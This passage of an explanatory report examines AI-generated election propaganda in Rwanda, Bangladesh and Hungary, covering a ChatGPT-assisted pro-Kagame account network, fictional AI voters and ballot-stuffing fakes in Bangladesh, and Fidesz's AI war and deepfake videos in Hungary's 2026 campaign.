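The election was a secondary subject. About 52% of the content concerned the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where Rwanda backs the M23 rebels, and 16% attacked Kagame's critics, according to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024). The rest praised his achievements. As the vote approached, several accounts began promoting hashtags such as #ToraKagame2024 ("vote Kagame").

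These posts contained no claims about how officials ran the election or counted the votes. Wack predicted that someone would cite them as evidence of Kagame's popularity and the election's legitimacy, but he gave no example of an official doing so.

### Signs of a language model

The network's operators gave themselves away by pasting ChatGPT's reply to a request into one post and their own instructions into others. The reply, which Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reproduces, began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas" and said each would end with a hashtag thanking Kagame.

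Older propaganda networks copied the same text from one account to another, which platforms can detect fairly easily. The researchers found that the Rwandan accounts mostly made the same points in slightly different words, usually in one or two sentences followed by a hashtag. Wack told Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, a follow-up article for Forbidden Stories, that hundreds of variations become repetitive because there are only so many ways to express one idea.

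Only some of the evidence points to AI. Some accounts posted identical messages almost simultaneously, and most posts went out during working hours, with fewer at weekends. These patterns suggest coordination, perhaps by people doing it as a job, but a team could produce them without a language model. The volume is ambiguous too. Spread evenly over the accounts from January to 20 June, 650,000 messages would come to about eight per account per day, which a person could easily write.

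OpenAI provided stronger confirmation because it could see how people were using ChatGPT. Following up the Clemson research, it banned accounts from Rwanda that were generating batches of comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) estimates that the network produced at least thousands of posts, far below 650,000, and notes that some accounts posted hundreds an hour. Wack calls ChatGPT one of the tools the network used, so VOA overstates AI's role by implying that it produced every message.

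The network also used images, some of which combined AI-generated elements with ordinary photo editing. One falsely linked Victoire Ingabire, an opposition politician who wanted to run for president, to armed violence by putting her face on the body of a militia fighter carrying a machine gun.

### Flooding a hashtag

The network used this volume of posts to make the Rwanda Classified investigation harder to find. In the days after publication, the 464 accounts produced 44% of all posts with the hashtag #RwandaClassified. Some of their posts tried to discredit the journalists, while others were about unrelated subjects, such as the European football clubs that Rwanda sponsors. Someone searching the hashtag for the investigation would have had to scroll past these posts.

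OpenAI found that none of the posts it identified had received more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. But a post can take up space in search results even if nobody likes it, and Wack thought that making the investigation harder to find was part of the aim. OpenAI also saw some of the election hashtags reach X's top ten trends in Rwanda, although other accounts were also using them. None of this shows that the campaign changed anyone's opinion or vote. Only about 9% of Rwandans use social media, according to The Continent's *Rwanda* (2026), so much of the intended audience was probably abroad.

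### Who ran the accounts

The Media Forensics Hub, the Clemson centre that published the study, calls the network "RPF-aligned", after Kagame's ruling party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. OpenAI linked the activity to "individuals in Rwanda". Neither description identifies a ministry or party office, but VOA attributed the campaign directly to Kagame's government. In Forbidden Stories' *In the West and online, Rwanda's influence machine keeps churning*, Michela Wrong, a British journalist and critic of Kagame, said that the online harassment she has faced is organised and that "it comes from the regime itself".

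Two years later Wrong helped produce better evidence that the state pays for this kind of work. She and James Okong'o reported in The Continent on a spreadsheet that someone had left publicly accessible. It lists nine people who post on X as ordinary patriotic Rwandans, with their phone numbers, equipment and monthly salaries of about $520 to $620. The Office of the Government Spokesperson ran the operation, which had an annual budget of about $85,600. The office did not answer the journalists' questions. One of the nine told the journalists they had reached the wrong person and suggested asking the office.

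The spreadsheet dates from January 2024, when many of the Clemson accounts became active. But The Continent does not connect its nine influencers to the 464 accounts, or report that the influencers used AI. The state could have run both operations, or party activists or a contractor could have run the larger one. Prudence Nsengumukiza, a former Rwandan journalist now working for Amnesty International, said that the authorities encourage young people to defend Kagame online and to open as many accounts as they can, offering free internet access and stipends as incentives. Some of the 464 accounts could therefore belong to sincere supporters, each posing as several people.

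The activity continued after the election and OpenAI's bans. Hervada reported another surge in early 2025, when M23 captured the Congolese city of Goma. One account that Wack had identified in 2024 posted 40 messages in 11 minutes calling for sanctions on Congo. Another shared images made with Grok, the AI system built into X, of the Congolese and South African presidents sitting on piles of minerals.

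### Why the speaker had to seem independent

People give more weight to praise from someone with nothing to gain. An American newsreader appears to have no reason to flatter Maduro, so a favourable report from him seems more credible than the same script read by a minister. The Rwandan accounts relied on numbers instead. Praise from several hundred citizens who each decided independently to post it would be some evidence of the president's popularity, but posts all written by one office show only what that office wants people to think, even if some of the account holders agree with them.

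This is also why honest labels would have defeated the purpose in Venezuela and Rwanda. A caption naming the sponsor of House of News would have removed any reason to use an American-sounding presenter, and the Rwandan posts would have been much less useful to Kagame if each had been labeled as part of a coordinated campaign. Biya's campaign, by contrast, could publish an AI-generated video under his own name because people expect a candidate to praise himself, and Operación Retuit could admit that its presenters were artificial because its reporting came from established newsrooms.

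## Bangladesh: generated campaign material before and after a change of government

AI-generated videos featured an invented newsreader and invented supporters during two parliamentary elections in Bangladesh. In January 2024, the ruling Awami League was certain to win, and the AI-generated clips that the Financial Times identified attacked either the party's opponents or the United States. A student-led uprising drove the government from power that August. Before the next election, in February 2026, supporters of several rival parties posted AI-generated videos, and some fabricated clips attacked the election itself.

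### Three clips before a one-sided vote

Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina faced no serious rival in the election of 7 January 2024. The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted it because it believed no election under her could be fair, and the authorities had arrested thousands of opposition leaders and activists. The Awami League and its allies won almost every seat, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook removes accounts linked to Awami League*.

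*Deepfakes for $24 a month* (Parkin, 2023), a Financial Times report published three weeks before the vote, described AI-generated clips that pro-government outlets and influencers had promoted. In September, the online news outlet BD Politico had posted one on X in which an anchor for "World News" accused American diplomats of interfering in the election and blamed them for political violence. The anchor was "Edward", a stock avatar from the Los Angeles company HeyGen, which charged as little as $24 a month.

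In a deepfake on Facebook, Tarique Rahman, the BNP leader then in exile, seemed to suggest that the party should "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. That position was potentially ruinous in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. The Tech Global Institute, a think tank, and the non-profit Witness both judged the video likely to be AI-generated. Meta removed it after the newspaper asked for comment. A BNP official said that Meta rarely answered the party's own requests.

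The third clip, made with software from the Israeli company D-ID, showed the leader of the BNP's youth wing lying about his age. Only the newsreader made a claim about the vote, saying that foreigners were meddling in it. Parkin does not report whether any of the clips was labelled as AI-generated.

AI played a small part in the campaign. Most false material still came from ordinary photo and video editing. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of the research firm Digitally Right told Parkin that AI disinformation was "still at an experimentation level".

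The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* (2023) discusses why a government with so little need of public opinion would use disinformation. Its anonymous sources said that disinformation had become a good way for pro-government journalists and young technology entrepreneurs to earn money. American pressure is another possible explanation. Washington imposed sanctions on officials of the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi security force, in December 2021, and the Biden administration soon became a target of disinformation. Two of Parkin's three clips fit this pattern: one accused American diplomats, and the other made Rahman look subservient to them. Such clips could help the government present its critics as servants of a foreign power, even if it didn't need their supporters' votes.

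### How close the clips were to the government

An outlet can be pro-government without being paid by the government. BD Politico did not answer Parkin's questions, and the article does not identify who posted the deepfake of Rahman. Prothom Alo's *Fake videos of BNP leaders being made, alleges Rizvi* reports that Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, a senior BNP official, alleged government backing for fake AI videos of the party's leaders, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

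A related network is better documented. In May 2024, Meta announced in its quarterly *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages with about 3.4 million followers. Some of the pages posed as news outlets, and a few used the BNP's name while attacking the party. Meta linked the network to people associated with the Awami League and the Center for Research and Information, which Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) describes as the party's research wing.

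According to Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party*, the information minister, Mohammad Ali Arafat, objected that Meta had offered no specific evidence. His objection was reasonable, because Meta published its conclusion without explaining how it had connected these people to the accounts. Meta's description of the network also doesn't mention AI or the clips in the Financial Times.

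State bodies published some earlier disinformation. In 2023 AFP found more than 700 articles under the names of 35 fake experts. Most of the articles favoured the government, and some had appeared on government websites. The Diplomat's sources said government agencies worked with the people producing disinformation. This history makes official involvement in the AI clips plausible, but nobody has traced one to a ministry or party office.

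### Seventy videos in eleven days

After Hasina fled to India, an interim government under Muhammad Yunus suspended the Awami League's political activities pending a trial over alleged crimes during the uprising. The party therefore could not contest the election of 12 February 2026. The main rivals were the BNP and its former ally Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party. Student leaders of the uprising had founded the National Citizen Party (NCP), which joined Jamaat's alliance. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) calls the vote the first genuinely competitive one since 2008. The BNP won 209 seats, and Rahman, the target of the Gaza deepfake, became prime minister.

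AI-generated campaigning began eight months before the vote. *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* (Toma, 2025), written for the Bangladeshi fact-checking and research organisation Dismislab, records all 70 distinct AI-generated political campaign videos that appeared on Toma's public Facebook feeds between 18 and 28 June 2025. Together they had more than 23 million views and one million reactions, an average of about 328,000 views each.

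Most of the videos showed a street interview with a fictional voter. In one, a woman returning from the market, with the line of vermilion in her hair that married Hindu women wear, said she would vote for Jamaat. In another, a tired rickshaw puller chose the party's symbol, a pair of scales, because he wanted justice. Others showed fruit sellers, labourers, professionals and a former Awami League supporter. Together, the videos made Jamaat, a conservative Islamic party, seem popular across class and religion.

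None of the 70 carried an AI label on Facebook, although Meta's rules required one. A viewer who took them for real interviews would have got a false impression of public opinion, even if every policy mentioned in them was real.

Jamaat's supporters appear to have started the trend. BNP supporters answered within days, and supporters of the NCP, the Awami League and the smaller party Islami Andolan followed. Toma gives no count for each party, and Facebook chooses what to show partly from a user's past activity, so one person's feed doesn't reliably show each party's share of the videos. Tracing the videos became harder when supporters of one party reposted another's attacks on a shared enemy.

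Jamaat's head of publicity, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, said the videos were "not part of any organised campaign" and attributed them to supporters and local media cells. He added that the party planned to use AI officially. A watermark on many of the clips led to a page called Jamaat Shibir Supporters, whose creators also said they had acted on their own. But Ishaq Khondoker, a member of the party's central council and a prospective candidate, had several of the videos on his page. The evidence therefore suggests that supporters made the videos and that at least one senior party figure helped spread them.

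### Which parties the videos favoured

In January 2026, Dismislab published another report on the subject, *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. Islam and Abrar followed 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI-generated videos, along with their YouTube and TikTok accounts. They found more than 800 videos in 15 days, including some that appeared on several platforms. About 60% of those on Facebook had no AI label. The labels on the rest appeared only in the main Facebook app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, the version for cheaper phones.

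The Daily Star newspaper monitored a watchlist of 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups. Bubun and Ayon (2026) report in *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters* that it found 97 AI-generated items from 19 of them, none of which was an official party account. The EU observers drew on a larger sample.

| Source | What it covers | AI-generated items | Parties favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | One author's Facebook feeds, 18–28 June 2025 | 70 | No count by party |
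| Bubun and Ayon | 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups, 14 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 97 | Jamaat 50, BNP 30, Awami League 17 |
| Islam and Abrar | 21 Facebook pages and their linked accounts, 1–15 January 2026 | More than 800 | No count by party |
| EU Election Observation Mission | About 900 Facebook pages and 300 TikTok accounts | 173 | Jamaat more than half, BNP one fifth |

The totals don't measure growth, because each study chose its material differently. But both studies that counted by party put Jamaat well ahead.

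Some of that lead may come from Dawn's choice of pages. According to its *Bangladesh election* (2026), about 26% of the accounts on the newspaper's watchlist leaned towards Jamaat and 14.5% towards the BNP, or roughly 157 and 89 accounts. That works out at 32 AI-generated items per 100 Jamaat-leaning accounts and 34 per 100 BNP-leaning ones, nearly the same rate. Jamaat had a clearer advantage in engagement, as four pages supporting it drew 78% of all likes, comments and shares, while the Awami League's supporters drew less than 1%.

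One page, Uttorbongo Television, accounted for most of this. It began in 2021 as Human Help, changed its name several times and started posting videos of AI-generated voters in December 2025. *They look like voters. They’re AI* (Rabbi, 2026) describes 35 such videos, which Dismislab identified from visual errors and a hidden Google watermark. The most popular, in which a fruit seller criticises the BNP, had more than eight million views. Another accuses BNP leaders of taking a disabled woman's money and apparently uses the face of a real survivor of the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse. The page told The Daily Star that it had no political ties. But an administrator of three other pages told Islam and Abrar that the aim was to see an Islamic party in power, and that the pages also earned money.

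The BNP was the main target in both elections. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) counts 72 cases that fact-checkers exposed, of which 47 targeted the BNP, 13 Jamaat and six the Awami League. Attacks on the BNP in 2023 helped the government, but by 2026 many came from supporters of Jamaat, the BNP's former ally.

### Fabricated evidence of fraud

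Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found fabricated videos accusing the election commission of stuffing ballot boxes before the vote. Its report does not say how many there were, who made them or whether AI generated all of them.

A Facebook video from polling day shows several people stamping papers, as supposed proof that all the voting in the Jashore-2 constituency had taken place overnight. Dismislab's *Election 2026 DisInfo live* (2026) notes that the ballot boxes in the video are coloured, while Bangladesh uses transparent ones, and a detection tool rated the video almost entirely AI-generated. A researcher at the fact-checking organisation FactWatch, writing in Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026), also describes AI-generated videos of ballot stamping, possibly including this one.

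Russian officials warned about fake footage of ballot stuffing but presented no forgery meant to deceive. Such forgeries circulated in Bangladesh, where independent fact-checkers could identify particular clips and explain what was wrong with them.

Many Bangladeshis had good reason to find overnight voting believable. On the same day, a clip spread of Dhaka's police commissioner saying that he had arrived to vote and learned that someone had already cast his ballot. He did say this, but he was talking about the 2018 election. Other users reposted a 2024 video of ballot stamping as if it were new.

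*2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026) collected 528 false claims about the election that nine fact-checking organisations had exposed between 11 December and 20 February. Only about 12% involved AI. The number of claims jumped to 95 in the last 48 hours before voting, but fact-checkers recorded only 11 AI-generated items in that period, including items on other political subjects. Most of the other claims used forged news graphics, old footage, or recordings of army security drills that users passed off as attacks on polling stations.

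The claims changed over the course of the election. Early rumours were that the vote would not take place, and one deepfake showed Yunus postponing it. On polling day, AI-generated videos showed two independent candidates withdrawing. Afterwards, posts claimed that rigging had cost Jamaat 53 seats, each lost by fewer than 5,000 votes. In fact, only 22 seats had margins that small, and Jamaat and its allies had won 11 of them.

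Nobody has established who made the Jashore-2 clip, and people on more than one side had a motive. The Awami League's supporters wanted to discredit an election their party could not enter, and Jamaat's supporters had a defeat to explain. TikTok accounts sympathetic to the Awami League drew about 183 million views with calls for a boycott. Analysts cited by Malay Mail (2026) said much of the wider disinformation came from India, but the newspaper found no evidence that the Indian government had organised it.

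The EU observers judged the election credible. They noted that polling staff did not always make the required checks during the count, but agents of both main parties watched the voting and most contestants accepted the outcome.

### Politics, tools and attention

The political change partly explains who used AI. HeyGen and D-ID would have sold to the opposition in 2023 too, but a party boycotting the election had no candidates to promote. In 2026 several parties needed votes, so their supporters had a reason to create fictional voters with AI. Because the election was competitive, the losing side also had a result to dispute. The two elections differed only in degree, since Toma mentions deepfakes of candidates withdrawing in 2024 as well.

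Better tools probably explain more of the increase in volume than the change of government does. The interim government had been in office for about ten months before the invented voters appeared in mid-June 2025, only weeks after Google released Veo 3. The makers of Jamaat Shibir Supporters confirmed they had used it. HeyGen's stock newsreaders of 2023 were much more limited. Some of this material might well have appeared even if Hasina had stayed in power, though perhaps from fewer parties.

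Researchers also searched more systematically in 2026. Several teams counted AI-generated videos before that year's vote, whereas the low figure for 2024 comes from cases that journalists and fact-checkers happened to find. The evidence that the 2024 campaign was one-sided may be incomplete for the same reason. AFP's fact-checking editor in Bangladesh told The Diplomat that groups close to the opposition also spread disinformation, although the government's side dominated.

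Unlike in the earlier election, the government in 2026, led by Yunus, was not seeking re-election, so the videos could not help an incumbent stay in power.

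## Hungary, 2026: a ruling party's generated scenes in an election it lost

Unlike Bangladesh's interim government, Hungary's government was seeking re-election in 2026. On 12 April, voters ended the 16-year rule of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, and gave a large majority to Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar. Fidesz and its allies had filled the campaign with AI-generated scenes of what they said a Tisza government would bring, including Hungarian soldiers dying in Ukraine and orders arriving by telephone from Brussels. The best-known clips were warnings of this kind and made no claim about turnout or the count.

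### A government that could lose

The V-Dem Institute downgraded Hungary to an electoral autocracy, according to CIVICUS's *Hungary’s new opportunity for democracy*. Lowy Institute's *Anti-democratic actors consolidate power* dates the change to 2019. In September 2022 the European Parliament voted 433 to 123 for a non-binding report that called the country a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy", according to DW's *MEPs slam Hungary as an 'electoral autocracy'* (2022).

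The case for the label rests mostly on what Fidesz did with the two-thirds majority it won in 2010. It narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, took over the election commission, redrew constituencies and added "bonus votes" that favoured the ruling party. *Hungary After Orbán*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites an estimate that Fidesz directly or indirectly controlled 80% of the media. In *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, Végh (2026) describes a government that pressured its critics but stopped short of open repression. It held regular, competitive elections under rules it kept changing to its own advantage, and manipulation on election day was limited.

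Fidesz rejected all of this. Its MEP Enikő Győri said the European Parliament wanted to put Hungary "under a protectorate, disregarding the free will of the Hungarian people". The party claimed MEPs wanted to withhold EU money because Fidesz had won the April 2022 election, according to Telex's *Fidesz reactions to the EP ruling* (2022).

Orbán's defeat strengthened his defenders' case that Hungary was not an autocracy. He conceded within hours, calling the result "painful, but clear". The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argues that an opposition could not win two-thirds of the seats in a real autocracy. This is a fair reply to anyone who said that Orbán could not lose or would refuse to leave, and to the Human Rights Watch official who wrote in 2022 that Hungarians were living "under tyranny". It is a weaker reply to the narrower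 charge that Hungary was an electoral authoritarian regime, where losing power is unlikely but possible. International observers found "no level playing field" even in the election that Orbán lost. Végh adds a reason why he didn't falsify the result. Large-scale fraud or repression could have deprived his government of the legitimacy it drew from elections and the foreign investment its economy depended on.

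For the study of propaganda, the label matters less than the fact that Fidesz needed real votes. Guinea's junta could announce a victory whether or not its messages had persuaded anyone. In Hungary, the main challenger was on the ballot, independent news sites could respond to the government, and Fidesz lost the official count.

### The soldier's execution

Fidesz's Budapest branch posted a Facebook video of a small girl at a window. Eurochild's *AI war video in Hungary’s campaign sparks child rights concerns* (2026) dates the post to 18 February 2026. The girl asks when her father will come home, and her mother, close to tears, says it will be soon. The video then cuts to the father, kneeling blindfolded in Hungarian uniform on a rain-soaked battlefield, where his captors shoot him in the head. A narrator gives the date of the election and says Fidesz is the safe choice.

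The clip lasts 33 seconds. Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026) confirmed that the clip was made with Google's AI models. It shows no identifiable person, so it is AI-generated but not a deepfake. Fidesz's central page also posted it, and the two versions had 714,000 and 842,000 views, according to Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest. The party is therefore responsible for publishing the clip, though it did not answer the BBC's question about who made it.

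Accounts differ on whether Fidesz labelled the clip. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, describes it as unlabelled. Kansara and Pálfi, in *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*, quote a text that begins "The video is an AI video, but the war is really horrible" and then says Magyar doesn't want people to see it. That sounds like a response to Magyar's protest, so Fidesz may have added the text to a later version.

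The original caption called the scene "only a nightmare now, but Brussels is preparing to make it a reality". Magyar called the video "soulless manipulation". Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, replied that the war was killing or seriously injuring more than a thousand people a day, and that "what we see is the reality of the war". The dispute was over whether a Tisza government would send Hungarians to die in Ukraine, not over whether people were dying there. Tisza had said that it would send neither troops nor weapons.

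The government made the same accusation in its own name. *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), a review of the campaign by the Hungarian media monitor Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, describes a government video that Orbán shared. In it, AI-generated young men go to the Ukrainian front as conscripts and come home in coffins. Nothing in the video indicated that it was fiction.

### The red telephone

Another clip, from early 2026, shows Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, calling Magyar on a red landline phone during a thunderstorm. She tells him in Hungarian to send money to Ukraine. He answers that the election has to be won first, and then everything will be possible. A narrator concludes that "Péter cannot say no to them."

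This clip is a deepfake, since it shows two real people saying things they never said. The National Resistance Movement, a pro-Fidesz activist group known by its Hungarian initials, NEM, shared it without disclosing that it was AI-generated. Kansara and Pálfi report that it had more than 3.7 million views and that NEM did not tell them whether it had made the clip. NEM is formally separate from Fidesz, but one of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, was a candidate on the Fidesz list, and in October 2025 the owner of Megafon, a network of pro-government influencers, bought the company behind NEM.

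Orbán posted the same clip on his own Facebook page and wrote that AI had made the scene, but that it "could become reality" if voters chose badly on 12 April. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* reports that Magyar called him a "petty fraudster", promised legal action and asked supporters to report the post to Meta, Facebook's owner. Magyar also suggested that Orbán record the "original version", with Vladimir Putin on the line.

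Orbán put his disclosure in the text of the post, where a reposted copy of the video would lose it. The disclosure was better in an AI-generated clip Gulyás had used the previous October, which showed Magyar raging at a computer. According to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), the clip's maker had put the words "AI-generated video" in the picture itself.

### How a labelled fiction can still accuse

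Orbán's caption acknowledged that the call had not taken place, but he did not withdraw the claims that Magyar takes orders from Brussels and would send Hungarian money to Ukraine once elected. The claim about Brussels is an accusation about a real person's loyalties that was either true or false on the day Orbán posted it, while the claim about Ukraine is a prediction that nobody could disprove before the vote. By writing that the scene "could become reality", Orbán used the admission that it was invented to introduce the accusation.

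Viewers can learn from a label how the pictures were made, but it doesn't help them judge whether the accusation is true. The label may even make the person posting the video seem candid.

Political cartoons have always made accusations without needing viewers to believe the scene is real. In the autumn of 2025, an image circulated of Manfred Weber, the German leader of the European Parliament's main centre-right group, leading Magyar on a leash to suggest that Magyar was subservient. A generated video makes the same kind of accusation with faces and voices, and EDMO cites experts who warn that such scenes can have a strong emotional effect even on people who know they are invented. Drawing on their work at Lakmusz, Fülöp and Teczár (2026) found in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* that most AI content in the campaign illustrated a political message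 and was not meant to pass as a recording.

This creates a difficulty for fact-checkers. Lakmusz decided not to check the war and telephone clips because viewers could easily recognise them as AI. That was reasonable for the images, and Orbán's followers would have learned nothing from a verdict of "AI-generated", since he had already told them so. But the accusation needed checking separately, against Tisza's manifesto and its politicians' statements.

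Lakmusz did check the supposed evidence for one part of it. In October 2025 Fidesz's youth wing, Fidelitas, launched a petition against conscription with a video of the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi apparently saying that Hungary should bring it back. Someone had cut off the start of his sentence, in which he said that the present situation did not call for it. A government pamphlet for pensioners later repeated the false quotation. NEM then put the doctored recording into an AI-generated video in which Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and force the man into the army. The scene was plainly invented, but Ruszin-Szendi's voice was real and the cut in his sentence was hard to notice.

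The accusation that Tisza would raise taxes had an even weaker basis. In September 2025 the news site Index published a 600-page document that it presented as the party's tax plans. The government based a "national consultation", a mass mail-in questionnaire, partly on this story and spent more than 8 billion forints advertising it. In February 2026 a court ruled that the document had nothing to do with Tisza. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a disinformation researcher, says that Orbán's party wrote and leaked the document (Desmarais 2026, *‘Fabricating proof’*), a claim that goes further than the ruling as reported.

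According to Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, state television's news programme also broadcast a NEM clip in which an AI-generated man in the street rejected the leaked plan. Tisza had not written that plan.

| Material | Who posted it | Disclosed as AI-generated | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier's execution | Fidesz's Budapest and central pages | Accounts differ | Tisza would take Hungary into the war |
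| Conscripts returning in coffins | The government, then Orbán | No | The same |
| Telephone call | NEM | No | Magyar would obey Brussels and pay for Ukraine |
| The same telephone call | Orbán | Yes, in the text of the post | The same |
| Man in the street | NEM, then state television | Not reported | Tisza would raise taxes |

Some clips and images were more conventional deceptions. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director and no relation to the prime minister, posted a realistic deepfake of Magyar talking about pensions. Magyar filed a criminal complaint. In March the pro-government outlet Ripost published a generated picture of a real event, the arrest of seven Ukrainian bank workers who were driving cash and gold through Hungary. It exaggerated the amount of money and made the workers look like mafiosi. The picture purported to show the arrest itself and had no caption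 about a possible future.

### After the advertising ban

Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU at the end of September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October, rather than comply with new EU transparency rules. The change affected Fidesz most. In the first nine months of 2025, the party, government agencies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all political ad spending on those platforms in Hungary.

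Columbia Gorge News reported in October that NEM had spent over €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube since 15 June, more than any other political organisation in the EU, mostly to promote unlabelled AI videos attacking Magyar. In the month after Meta's ban, NEM still spent at least €62,000 on Facebook. Its earlier spending averaged roughly €400,000 a month, so the ban appears to have cut spending by around 85%, although the later figure is a minimum and excludes YouTube.

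Generated fiction helped advertisers get round the ban, because a platform can identify an advertisement as political much more easily when it names a party or shows a well-known politician than when it tells a sad story about an invented soldier. Political Capital found that advertisers evaded the filters by using fictional or stylised scenes without recognisable politicians, and by relaunching advertisements soon after Meta removed them.

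The best-documented example is a Facebook page called Nem a mi háborúnk ("Not our war"), examined in Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026). Between 3 January and 20 February, the page posted 15 AI-generated videos, three of them repeats. In the videos, a bridegroom dies at the front, a school-leaver goes from graduation to his funeral, and a pregnant woman loses her partner. None of them names a party or identifies the war. The page had only 338 followers, but its videos were played 793,500 times, helped by 132 advertisements. Of these, 93 targeted only the five towns in the constituency of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, and the other 39 targeted the whole country. Meta removed 18 of the advertisements for being too violent and none for being political.

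The page had no official tie to Tuzson or Fidesz. Its name was the slogan of the Fidelitas petition, and one of its later videos used the closing line of the Fidesz execution clip. The president of Fidelitas followed the page, as did Marianna Márky, a local Fidesz politician who helped with Tuzson's campaign and shared the page's first video. These links make it very likely that whoever ran the page wanted Tuzson to win. They do not show who paid for the advertisements, and anyone could have copied a public slogan.

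Fidesz also tried to replace advertising with volunteers. It set up two online groups, the Warriors' Club and the Digital Civic Circles, whose members were supposed to like and share its posts. Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves*, an investigation based on nearly twenty anonymous sources with insight into the party, found that local politicians struggled to fill their recruitment quotas. One met his quota only by signing up one of his children and an 80-year-old neighbour.

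Evading the ban on political advertising did not make up for the advertising Fidesz had lost. Fewer political advertisements appeared than in earlier campaigns. In Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték, says the ban's importance is hard to overestimate. She thinks Fidesz would otherwise have spent hundreds of millions of forints or more on discrediting Tisza's candidates one by one.

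### Generated material on the other side

The opposition used AI much less. Magyar and several other Tisza politicians posted AI-generated *Time* magazine covers showing them as Person of the Year, which were flattering to them but didn't accuse anyone else of anything.

A more serious case involved a media outlet with ties to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller opposition party. In February and March 2026 it published realistic AI-generated interviews with supposed postal voters, mostly Hungarian citizens living abroad, who said they were voting for Fidesz. The Democratic Coalition wanted to abolish postal voting for this group. Fülöp and Teczár judge that the aim was to stir up hatred of these voters, even among viewers who saw that the interviews were fake. The interviews used much the same technique as NEM's man in the street and targeted ordinary citizens.

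Magyar also misled voters, though without AI, by claiming that it was Fidesz that wanted to bring back conscription. In *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*, Lakmusz found no such initiative and thought Magyar was probably relying on something Orbán had said 25 years earlier. But Lakmusz did not find opposition parties pushing AI-generated content in anything like the volume that Fidesz and its allies did, and no opposition party had a state broadcaster to show it.

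### The result

| Party | Domestic list vote | Seats (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 55.8% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 36.3% | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.9% | 6 |

Tisza won 71% of the seats with 56% of the domestic list vote, according to Political Capital's final figures. This put it well over the 133 seats needed to change the constitution. Turnout was a record 79.56%, according to Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day*. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, points out that Orbán had designed the system to reward the largest party because he expected to face a divided opposition. Once Magyar had united most of the opposition, the same rules benefited Tisza.

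### What the polls show about the war campaign

Fidesz's central message became less persuasive while the party was spending heavily on it. The share of Hungarians who perceived an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to surveys by the research institute Policy Solutions that Political Capital cites. In Political Capital's own survey, 62% did not accept that Ukraine and its Western backers wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, though 78% of government supporters did. Polling by the 21 Research Centre, published the day after the execution clip appeared, shows the same divide, with 57% of Fidesz voters but statistically none of Tisza's thinking that a Tisza government would lead the country into the war.

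Fidesz was also losing the competition for attention, even though it published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts between 13 January and 13 March drew 4.8 million interactions, against 2.8 million for Orbán's. These totals don't show how people would vote, and they count angry comments the same as admiring ones.

*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports on a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that Political Capital conducted between 23 and 26 March. Of those surveyed, 73% said they had encountered AI-generated political content on social media, and 90% considered using it in politics entirely unacceptable. Among those who had come across deepfakes, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real and 37% had at some point believed a false one.

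The last figure seems to conflict with Lakmusz's view that most of the clips were easy to recognise. Both may be right, since the survey covered manipulated content in general and a single realistic clip was enough for someone to answer yes. Disapproval also does not prove that people were unaffected, because someone can find the execution video disgraceful and still feel more anxious about war after watching it.

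### Rival explanations for the defeat

Magyar was ahead before most of these clips were made. A Medián poll from June 2025 found that 53% of respondents considered him competent to be prime minister, against 44% for Orbán, and that more people expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one. The generated scenes therefore cannot explain how Fidesz fell behind, though their failure to restore its lead still needs explaining.

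Many analysts begin their explanation of the defeat with living standards. Inflation was high, growth had stalled and, from the end of 2022, the EU suspended part of Hungary's funding over corruption and breaches of the rule of law. Kelemen argues that voters tolerated corruption while their own lives were improving, and stopped tolerating it when that was no longer true. On this account, prices and corruption are part of the same explanation, because corruption helped cause the loss of EU money and made the decline harder to forgive.

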